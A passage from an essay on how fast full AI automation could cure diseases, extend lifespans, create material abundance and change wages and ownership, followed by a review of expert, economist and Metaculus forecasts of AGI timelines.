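History also counts against the idea that better tools quickly lead to treatments. Jack Scannell, another co-author, is known for "Eroom's law" (Moore's law backwards), the observation that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Many of the tools Amodei admires, including genome sequencing, arrived during that decline.

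Amodei would reply that those tools went to a limited number of human researchers, while AI could do nearly everything biologists do, including inventing the measurements that Koller says are missing. Both think progress depends on better measurement, but they disagree about how soon it would produce results. The record so far favours Koller, but we can't tell from it what would happen if millions of first-rate biologists started work at once.

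### Results in patients, 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with an FDA decision due in early 2027, but its status as an AI drug is doubtful because its makers relied on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, with 60 past Phase I and eight past Phase II.

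Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), whose figures Dubach summarises, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I, against a historical average of 40–65%. About 40% passed Phase II, which is similar to other drugs, though this figure is based on very few drugs. So AI seems to be better at making molecules that are safe and that the body absorbs well, but not yet at picking ones that treat the disease.

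Individual results are mixed. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI for a disease that scars the lungs, improved patients' breathing capacity in a small trial in 2025. A drug from another AI company, Recursion, proved safe but showed little sign of working (Fortune, 2025). Moderna and Merck have used AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour, and this approach has reached Phase III. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, consider it the most notable late-stage example, but point out that it uses AI more to make decisions for individual patients than to develop drugs.

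All of this evidence is out of date, because a drug that finishes Phase II in 2026 usually began with software from at least five years ago, which was far weaker than today's. The results therefore count against the claim that AI has already transformed medicine, but they are weak evidence about what current systems could do.

### More ideas than experiments

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of these scientists, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Hall also notes that the participants came from online panels, so heavy AI users may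 be overrepresented.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, estimates that AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16. It estimates that present technology about doubles output in computational fields, while laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry (reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic*, 2026).

Faster thinking can't shorten the time a project spends waiting for experiments. A field can still speed up by running more projects at once, but that takes more laboratories and more people to work in them.

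Today's laboratory robots can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that work with animals is much harder to automate. Full automation of labour would supply workers to test the many hypotheses now waiting, which would clear much of the backlog. Experiments would still take as long as the cells, animals and patients need, and that time is a much smaller part of the delay for a bacterial infection than for Alzheimer's.

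### Parallel trials, simulation and new rules

Researchers can test many drugs at once. If each has a chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Chance that each drug succeeds | Drugs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 6% (about the present rate) | 49 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 50% | 5 |

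A rich, automated economy could afford to test 49 drugs for every common disease, but finding enough patients would be harder. At present pass rates, about 11 of the 49 drugs would enter Phase III. Those trials would need between 3,300 and 33,000 patients in total, which is more than many rare diseases have.

The drugs would also have to work in different ways, because 49 drugs aimed at the same wrong target would all fail. Companies now tend to pursue the same familiar targets. Koller found that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it.

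The table shows that better predictions would help more than extra trials. Some companies hope to get them by simulating patients. In 2026 a drug for a rare muscle disease, which Novartis had expected to earn $5 billion a year at its peak, missed its goal in a late-stage trial. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes efforts to catch such failures on a computer first. An article in Time (2026) suggests that if AI could simulate the immune system, engineers could design ways to prevent cancer at its earliest stages.

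Current models are a long way from that. In a 2025 test, simple linear formulas predicted cells' responses to a disturbance as well as five large AI models did, according to the newsletter Diving into Genetics and Genomics. Even a much better simulation would have to match the results of many real trials before doctors could trust it with a new kind of drug. Simulation is therefore more likely to reduce the number of failed trials than to replace the final trial that shows a drug works.

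Changing the rules could also save time. Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that the field needs regulatory reform as well as more data. Another investor, Bijan Salehizadeh, doubted that AI would soon help with the biggest costs, such as opening hundreds of trial sites and recruiting patients. Full automation would remove much of his objection. New rules could merge trial phases or allow earlier approval, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years.

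Taken together, these estimates suggest that treatments for many fast-moving diseases are plausible within ten years of full automation. Two or three decades seem a safer guess for slow brain diseases and thousands of rare diseases, unless researchers find early signs they can rely on.

### Why curing diseases isn't enough

Among adults, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Benjamin Gompertz noticed this kind of pattern in 1825, and it limits how much people can gain from curing one disease at a time. Someone saved from cancer at 85 still has the heart, brain and lungs of an 85-year-old. Halving the risk of death at every age adds only about one doubling time, or eight years, to a typical life:

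| Deaths prevented at every adult age | Years added to a typical life |
|---|---|
| 20% (roughly, all cancer) | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 99% | 53 |

Medicine would have to prevent about 99.8% of deaths at every age to raise a typical lifespan from 80 to 150 in this way. Slowing ageing would be far more effective. If the risk of death after age 30 doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, people would live to about 114, a gain that would otherwise require preventing around 95% of deaths.

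Amodei argues that a lifespan of 150 years would continue the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy almost doubled. As he acknowledges, that rise came mostly from saving children, so it is poor evidence about ageing. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%, and that some turtles live 200 years. Rats usually die within about three years, though, so researchers can see quickly whether a treatment has worked.

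Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, and researchers give it to 5,000 people aged 70 while another 5,000 get a placebo. If 70-year-olds have a 2% yearly risk of death, the results would be roughly:

| Years since the trial began | Deaths with placebo | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 214 | 205 |
| 5 | 588 | 528 |
| 8 | 1,031 | 870 |

After two years, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and after five it would still be doubtful. It would be clear only after about eight years, even though this drug is better than anything that exists. Recruiting ten times as many people wouldn't make it clear in two years, because the groups would have aged almost equally by then.

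A treatment that reversed ageing would be much easier to prove effective. If it gave 70-year-olds the death risk of 50-year-olds, about 18 people in the treated group would die in the first year, compared with 103 in the control group. Amodei's point about large effects therefore applies to ageing too, but only if AI can repair old bodies rather than just slow their decline.

### Can biomarkers stand in for longer lives?

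To avoid the wait, researchers use biomarkers, which are measurements meant to show how fast someone is ageing. An ageing clock, for example, estimates a person's age or risk of death from blood proteins or chemical marks on DNA. Amodei thinks reliable biomarkers may be what ageing research needs most, provided that a drug can't improve the reading without improving the person's health.

Rentosertib shows how hard it is to tell whether a drug slows ageing. In September 2026, researchers used six protein-based clocks to estimate the ages of patients from the lung trial, and found signs that the drug had lowered their predicted age (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*). But a drug that treats lung disease could change blood proteins without slowing ageing in the rest of the body. The trial was also far too small and short to show whether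 the drug helped anyone live longer.

People with older clock readings tend to die sooner, but nobody has yet shown that lowering the reading with a treatment makes people live longer. Different clocks can also give different results for the same treatment. In CALERIE, a two-year trial in which healthy adults ate less, one DNA-based clock showed that ageing had slowed by 2–3%, while two others showed no significant change.

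Relying on the wrong measurement can be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. In a later large trial that tracked deaths, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

To validate a clock, researchers have to record both its readings and people's deaths in the same trials. This takes the years that the clock is supposed to save, but after a few such trials, later ones could be short. Shaywitz adds that a company that pays for this work may also help its competitors, so governments or charities may have to fund it. Old blood samples from finished trials could speed up validation, though they can't validate a clock for a wholly new kind of treatment. For a drug that only slows ageing, convincing proof would therefore probably come about ten years after its invention, even with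 superintelligence.

### Escape velocity and thousand-year lives

People alive now might not need a complete cure for ageing. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Someone with *R* years left, who gains *a* years for each year lived, survives for *R*/(1 − *a*) years if *a* is less than 1:

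| Years gained per year | Survival of someone with 30 years left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 years |
| 0.25 | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 60 years |
| 0.9 | 300 years |
| 1 or more | No limit from ageing |

From 1840 to 2000, life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived country rose by about 0.25 years per year. Older people gained much less, so progress in extending their lives would have to speed up far more than fourfold to reach escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least one year per year.

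Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 might be enough to reach escape velocity, because people would have so long to wait for the next treatment, but he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. It would also be hard to know when it had happened, since someone who was 80 in 2035 wouldn't turn 150 until 2105. Falling death rates among the very old would give an earlier sign, but any claim to have reached escape velocity would still be a forecast, because it depends on treatments that nobody has invented yet.

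People who had stopped ageing would still die from accidents, violence and new infections. If their risk of death stayed at 0.1% a year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, they would live another 1,000 years on average. Of 1,000 such people, about 905 would be alive after a century, half after 693 years, 368 after 1,000 years and seven after 5,000. At that rate, a world of eight billion people who never aged would have about eight million deaths a year, compared with roughly 60 million now.

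## How soon could everyone live in material abundance?

The world could become rich in goods before researchers had cured the slowest diseases, because making houses, cars and power stations doesn't involve waiting for living bodies to respond to treatment, as medicine does. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, machines could give every person on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American. Whether everyone would get the goods depends on who owns the machines.

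### How much is enough?

Abundance needs a definition before anyone can put a date on it. One possible bundle, set somewhat above what the average American has now, is:

| For each person | World average today | Bundle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 25 square metres | 100 square metres | 4-fold |
| Energy for all purposes | 2.4 kilowatts | 20 kilowatts | 8-fold |
| Food supply | 3,000 calories a day | 3,900 calories a day | 1.3-fold |
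| Cars | 0.2 | 1 | 5-fold |
| Care and housework by robots | Almost none | 2 hours a day | From nothing |

The figures for today are rough. Energy is the best single guide to the whole bundle, because it includes the energy that farms and factories use on each person's behalf. Supplying this energy to 8.2 billion people would take about 164 TW, which Binder's plastic solar panels could produce on a twelfth of the world's deserts.

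Binder estimates in AI Frontiers that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. He doesn't itemise this figure, but it is similar in size to the bundle's eightfold rise in energy. It leaves out luxuries that only cheap robots would make affordable, such as round-the-clock care. Even giving everyone two hours of help a day would take about 820 million robots, each working 20 hours a day. At $30,000 each, they would cost $25 trillion, which is about a fifth of the world's current annual output but only 2% of annual output in an economy ten times as large.

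### From machines to houses

Output must double 3.3 times to grow tenfold. In Binder's central case, the first doubling takes a little over four years and the second a little over two. If people reinvest half of output, later doublings take 20 months each, and output reaches ten times today's level in just under nine years. Consumption would then be only about six times today's level, because people would consume half of output, down from about four-fifths now.

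The next table extends Binder's model, with a half-year delay for new capital, to ten times today's output. It assumes that later doublings take 1.2 years if people reinvest as much as possible and three years if they reinvest 30%.

| Share of output reinvested | Years until output is ten times today's | Goods for people at that point (today = 1) | Years until people get ten times as much, without changing the share |
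|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 8 | 1 | Never |
| 50% | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 30% | 12–13 | 9 | 13 |

In the top row, the economy grows fastest but makes nothing extra for anyone to enjoy. At some point it has to switch from building machines to building things people want.

People get far more goods in total if the economy reinvests first and switches to consumption late. Suppose an economy starts by making one unit of goods a year, and doubles every year if it reinvests everything. People who always take half receive about 45 units over ten years, while those who take nothing for nine years and everything in the tenth receive 512. Economists call the general result the turnpike theorem, because a long journey is quicker by motorway even if the motorway is out of the way. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, people keep today's living standard while they wait, and within a few years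 they consume more at saving rates of 60–80% than they would at lower ones.

Housing shows why it helps to build the machines first. The bundle requires about 600 billion square metres of new homes, and the world adds roughly 6 billion square metres of buildings a year. At ten times that pace, the homes would take ten years. But construction is about four times as large a share of Binder's fastest-growing economy as it is of today's. At ten times today's output, that economy could build 40 times as much as the world does now and finish the homes in two and a half years. Added to the eight years in the table's top row, that makes a little over ten years for the whole bundle.

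The planner in Binder's model can switch away from building machines at any time. Real owners might prefer to keep building machines, or to build weapons, and nothing in the model would make them stop.

All these times come from tables for the American economy, so applying them to the whole world is a guess. Much of Africa has few power stations or machine tools, so it would start further behind. China makes more than half of the world's steel and much of its machinery, which are what the American economy lacks. If only the United States grew this way, its output would have to rise about 40-fold to reach ten times what the world makes now. That would take about 12 years, and Americans would then have to give nearly all of that output to the rest of the world.

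MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everyone having a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. A billionaire who spends $30 million a year spends about 2,000 times the world's average output per person, which is roughly $14,000. Raising the average to that level would take 11 doublings, or about 22 years if people reinvested half of output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would come close to the limit of what sunlight on Earth can supply. Better technology could make ordinary people better off than today's billionaires in some respects, such as health, but there isn't enough space for everyone to have a private island.

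### What more output can't supply

Some things will stay scarce however much factories make. If everyone becomes ten times as rich, houses on the best beach will cost about ten times as much, and no more people will live there. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect the very rich to bid up the price of such places but not of ordinary houses around Kansas City. Land in general is still cheap. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land is expensive where people want to be near a beach or each other, and robots can't make more of those locations.

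Status is scarce by definition, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. Care from another person is scarce too. If everyone wanted two hours of paid human attention a day, a quarter of humanity would have to work eight hours a day, seven days a week, to provide it. Robots could do the lifting and cleaning, but cost disease would make a human nurse or music teacher a luxury.

So an economy could provide the whole bundle while many people still felt poor, because they most wanted a better position than their neighbours. This is a good reason to define abundance by what people have rather than by whether they are satisfied.

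### Wages when machines can do every job

Most people now get their share of output by working. If machines cost 8% of the present wage, as Binder estimates, an employer who didn't care whether a person or a machine did a $30-an-hour job would pay a person no more than $2.40 an hour. Prices would fall too, so $2.40 might buy more than it does today.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as the original workers, wages return to where they started once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other, and the original workers' total wages rise. Limited land and minerals make the outlook worse, because people have to share them with the robots.

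If natural resources keep 5% of income and only machines get better, wages change in proportion to

*Y*<sup>1 − *ρ*/0.95</sup>, with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

where *Y* is output and *σ* now measures how readily machines replace workers. If workers start with 60% of income and output rises tenfold, the results are:

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Wages, compared with before | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
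| 2 | 3.0 | 18% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.9 | 5% |

Full automation might not lead to the bottom row, because customers may prefer a person even when a machine is just as good. Trammell and Korinek point out that Americans still spend a lot on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them. But even in the top row, the income of a worker with no other source of money only triples while the economy's output grows tenfold, so wages alone wouldn't bring everyone the bundle on Binder's schedule.

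In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that workers' share of income would fall to zero. He argues that unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a zero share would require the number of machines to grow forever. But investors would stop adding machines once the return, after wear and obsolescence, fell below the 3–5% a year that savers demand. Workers might then keep 20% or 40% of income.

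This is right in theory, but the limit is a long way off. Capital in Binder's economy earns more than 50% a year after wear, so returns would have to fall by about nine-tenths to reach it. With resources taking only 5% of income, returns wouldn't fall that far until the economy was far too large for Earth to power. Faster obsolescence would bring the limit closer, but it would have to destroy about half the value of all machines every year.

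### Who would own the machines

If wages supply little of people's income, the rest has to come from property or the government. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and many others own little except a house, which can't be used to make robots.

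The gap could then keep widening. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 50% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests half. After 20 years the first is almost 20 times as rich. In the past, adding machines made workers scarcer relative to machines and raised their wages, which limited this kind of divergence. That limit would disappear once machines can replace workers.

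Poor countries could lose even more. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because imported machines made their underused workers more productive. Full automation would remove that advantage. Minerals wouldn't make up for it, since they account for little of the world's income and foreigners own many of poor countries' minerals.

### Would governments still look after people?

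Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder argues in AI Frontiers that this need has helped keep rulers accountable, and that full automation could turn every state into something like a petrostate, whose rulers live off oil and can ignore the public.

Petrostates vary a great deal in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Rulers who don't need their people may still provide for them, especially if they fear a revolt or an election. A robot army would remove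 the fear of revolt, and perhaps the fear of elections too.

The hopeful reply is that, as output grew, the owners of the machines could make everyone wealthy by giving away a small share of it. If they shared out a tenth of the goods equally and kept the rest, everyone would reach the wealthy American's standard once output was 100 times today's, only five and a half years later than with equal shares. If they shared out just 1%, it would take about 11 years longer than with equal shares, and output would have to be 1,000 times today's. Solar panels on all the world's land could supply only about 300 times today's energy, so on Earth such a small share might never be enough.

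Trammell and Patel also think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to worry that taxes discourage work. Voters may also find it fairer to tax inherited machines than wages.

Material abundance may not reach everyone just because it becomes cheap to provide. Around 800 million people still live on less than $3 a day, although raising them all to that level would cost well under 1% of world output. The number has fallen by more than half since 1990, mostly because people in poor countries found more productive work, and full automation would remove that way out of poverty.

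Taxing the machines would also be hard for any one country, because investors could put their money elsewhere. Suppose they start with equal amounts at home and abroad, then invest all their returns abroad. They would have twice as much abroad as at home after a little over eight years at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive global tax on capital, though they admit that agreeing on one would be very difficult. Albrecht adds that introducing such a tax too early would hurt workers, because they would have less equipment and so earn lower wages. These positions are compatible if the tax starts low and rises as wages stop mattering, but by then the owners of capital might be powerful enough to block the increase.

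Companies and politicians have begun proposing ways to share ownership before that happens. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by another 50%, and the fund might pay some of the money directly to people. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the US government to own half of the major AI companies, a stake worth about $7 trillion. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, calls this bad policy, partly because AI companies are so unlike the industries that pay for existing national funds. The government's stake would be worth about $20,000 per American, or about $850 per person if shared among everyone on Earth. But the 96% of people who live outside the US would have no claim on it, because it would belong to the US government.

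## What do experts and forecasters expect?

Surveys and forecasting websites have gathered thousands of predicted dates for human-level AI, but very few for what would follow it. Even the dates for human-level AI can move by decades when a question is reworded.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and found a 69-year gap between their forecasts for the automation of tasks (2047) and of occupations (2116). The answers were two years old when a journal published them in October 2025. They are now useful mainly as history and as a lesson in how to ask such questions.

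AI Impacts, which ran the survey, received 1,714 answers about tasks. Before the main question about occupations, the 774 people who answered it estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This probably drew their attention to the jobs hardest to automate. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have made the dates people gave for tasks earlier.

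A second difference in wording mattered too. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event reached a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability within a certain number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers:

| Machines outperform people at | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance in the longer run |
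|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5 | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 40 | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

People asked for a date put a 50% chance of task automation 20 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 40 years away.

Few respondents held views close to the average. Many thought full automation of occupations by 2100 was almost certain, and many others thought it had almost no chance. Adamczewski combines the two questions and uses the median respondent instead of the average, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Those dates are a fairer summary than 2047 or 2116 alone, although Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is better than the average for this survey.

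Opinions can also change quickly. The date for tasks barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 round. The date for occupations went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. Grace wrote in a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon", but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them.

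### The wait after human-level AI

The 2023 survey also asked what would happen after machines could outperform people at every task, which is close to full automation of labour. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If the chance rose steadily in between, it would reach 50% after about 24 years. The median chances of a dramatic acceleration in the world's technological progress were 20% within two years and 80% within 30.

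Respondents also judged an argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being right. These views had hardly changed since 2016. But the respondents were experts on AI rather than on factories or economic growth, and they answered well before METR measured faster progress at Anthropic.

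Forecasters on the website Metaculus seem to expect a much shorter wait, but they are estimating the time from the first weak AGI, not from full automation of labour, to the first superintelligent AI (casens, 2021, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*). Weak AGI here means a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In October 2025 the median forecast was about 33 months, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from nine months to eleven years. The median had been 42 months in late 2024, according to casens, and 30 months in mid-2025, when Metaculus showed a 12% chance that the wait would exceed 50 years.

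Metaculus defines superintelligence as AI that can match the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, or can learn to do so within a week. This includes cooking and professional sport, for which the AI may design robots. An AI that met this standard could do nearly every human job, so the 33 months end at roughly the start of full automation. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked instead about a superintelligent "oracle", and the median forecast was 22 months.

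In another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how long after AGI world output will first rise 25% above its previous record in a single year. That is nearly explosive growth, so the question comes closer to measuring a change in the physical economy. The median was about four years in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. The forecast range extended below zero, so some forecasters thought the jump could come before AGI.

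### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. AI could meet this standard without robots and while costing up to five times as much to run as human labour.

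The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't, their figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

The same experts expected large effects sooner. They rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would matter as much as agriculture by 2040, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Together these make 35%, but the experts' AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A few very high answers could have raised the average. If not, the experts either expect AI to transform society before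 it meets the definition of AGI, or they answered inconsistently.

### Are the panel's answers probabilities?

In 2025, the panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days or weeks. But the experts had been asked to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, argued that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. For example, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a much higher chance of winning the election.

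Two people could answer 23% and mean different things. One might think there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will say progress was rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The other might be sure that progress won't be rapid, but expect 23% of the panel to say it was. The answers can be read as probabilities only if nearly everyone on the panel would agree about what had happened.

Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the method because it lets the institute reward people for accurate answers, but agreed that the report should explain the wording. The institute later corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI largely avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

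Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, with robots unloading dishwashers in some homes and AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. No option described stagnation, so respondents might have taken the slow scenario as the least they should expect. Murphy replied that "best match" covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The institute can't tell how much the options influenced respondents without testing different ones.

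The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When the same institute asked in 2023 about the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% among people who gave a percentage and one in 15 million among those who gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### Economists expect much less growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists asked about similar scenarios were far more cautious than Metaculus forecasters. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year without assuming any scenario, slightly faster than official forecasts, and by 3.5% if the rapid scenario came true by 2030. At 3.5%, output would double in about 20 years, whereas Binder's central estimate for the first doubling after full automation is four to five years.

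The economists still expected large changes in the rapid scenario. They thought that by 2050 only 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, down from 62% now, and that the richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth.

Karger and colleagues found that people disagree about long-run growth mostly because they expect different effects from the same progress in AI, rather than different amounts of progress. They present this as evidence against Cunningham's view that economists and AI optimists differ mainly about how capable AI will become.

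The survey is good evidence about the rapid scenario, but that scenario stops short of full automation. In it, AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can "assist" in any home or factory. Respondents could still disagree about how much work would be left for people and how quickly anyone would adopt the machines. The 3.5% is therefore not a forecast for an economy that needs no human workers, and no comparable survey seems to have asked economists for one.

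### When AI research speeds up

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar disagreement in a 2025 pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The measure of progress combined better algorithms with greater computing power. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

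The experts and superforecasters almost agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, once they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Testing AI on such projects could therefore settle much of their disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about what that progress would do to the world. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast. The experts mostly took this acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. With only 18 participants,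 the exact percentages mean little, but a gap this large is hard to explain by chance.

### Individual forecasts

Several well-known forecasters expect things to happen much sooner than the panel does:

| Forecast | What it times | Physical work included? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | No | Probably 2027 |
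| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert AI | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | No | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Not specified | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Yes | Median 2040 |
| Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | No | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

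The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration there. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

They then tried several ways of extending the trend. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives AI that can replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The project's own model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate, and a later date if they also require a slower pace in May 2026. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic, so they are less independent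 than they look. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for a similar change of mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. According to Epoch AI, Erdil used to argue publicly that it would take several decades, so his median of 2040 suggests that he now expects a shorter wait too. Erdil still expects full automation about a decade after Patel expects AI to equal the best experts. Robots could explain much of that difference, as they do between Cotra and Lee.

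None of the dates in the table says how long a transformed world would take to follow.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had little professional experience, and half expected machines able to do every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

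| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
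| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted AI test scores well but did worse on events outside the laboratory, where they had less data to extrapolate from. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A good record of predicting next year's test scores therefore doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust.

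The institute's panel has been too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before that survey had closed. These misses are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late for AGI as the panel defines it.

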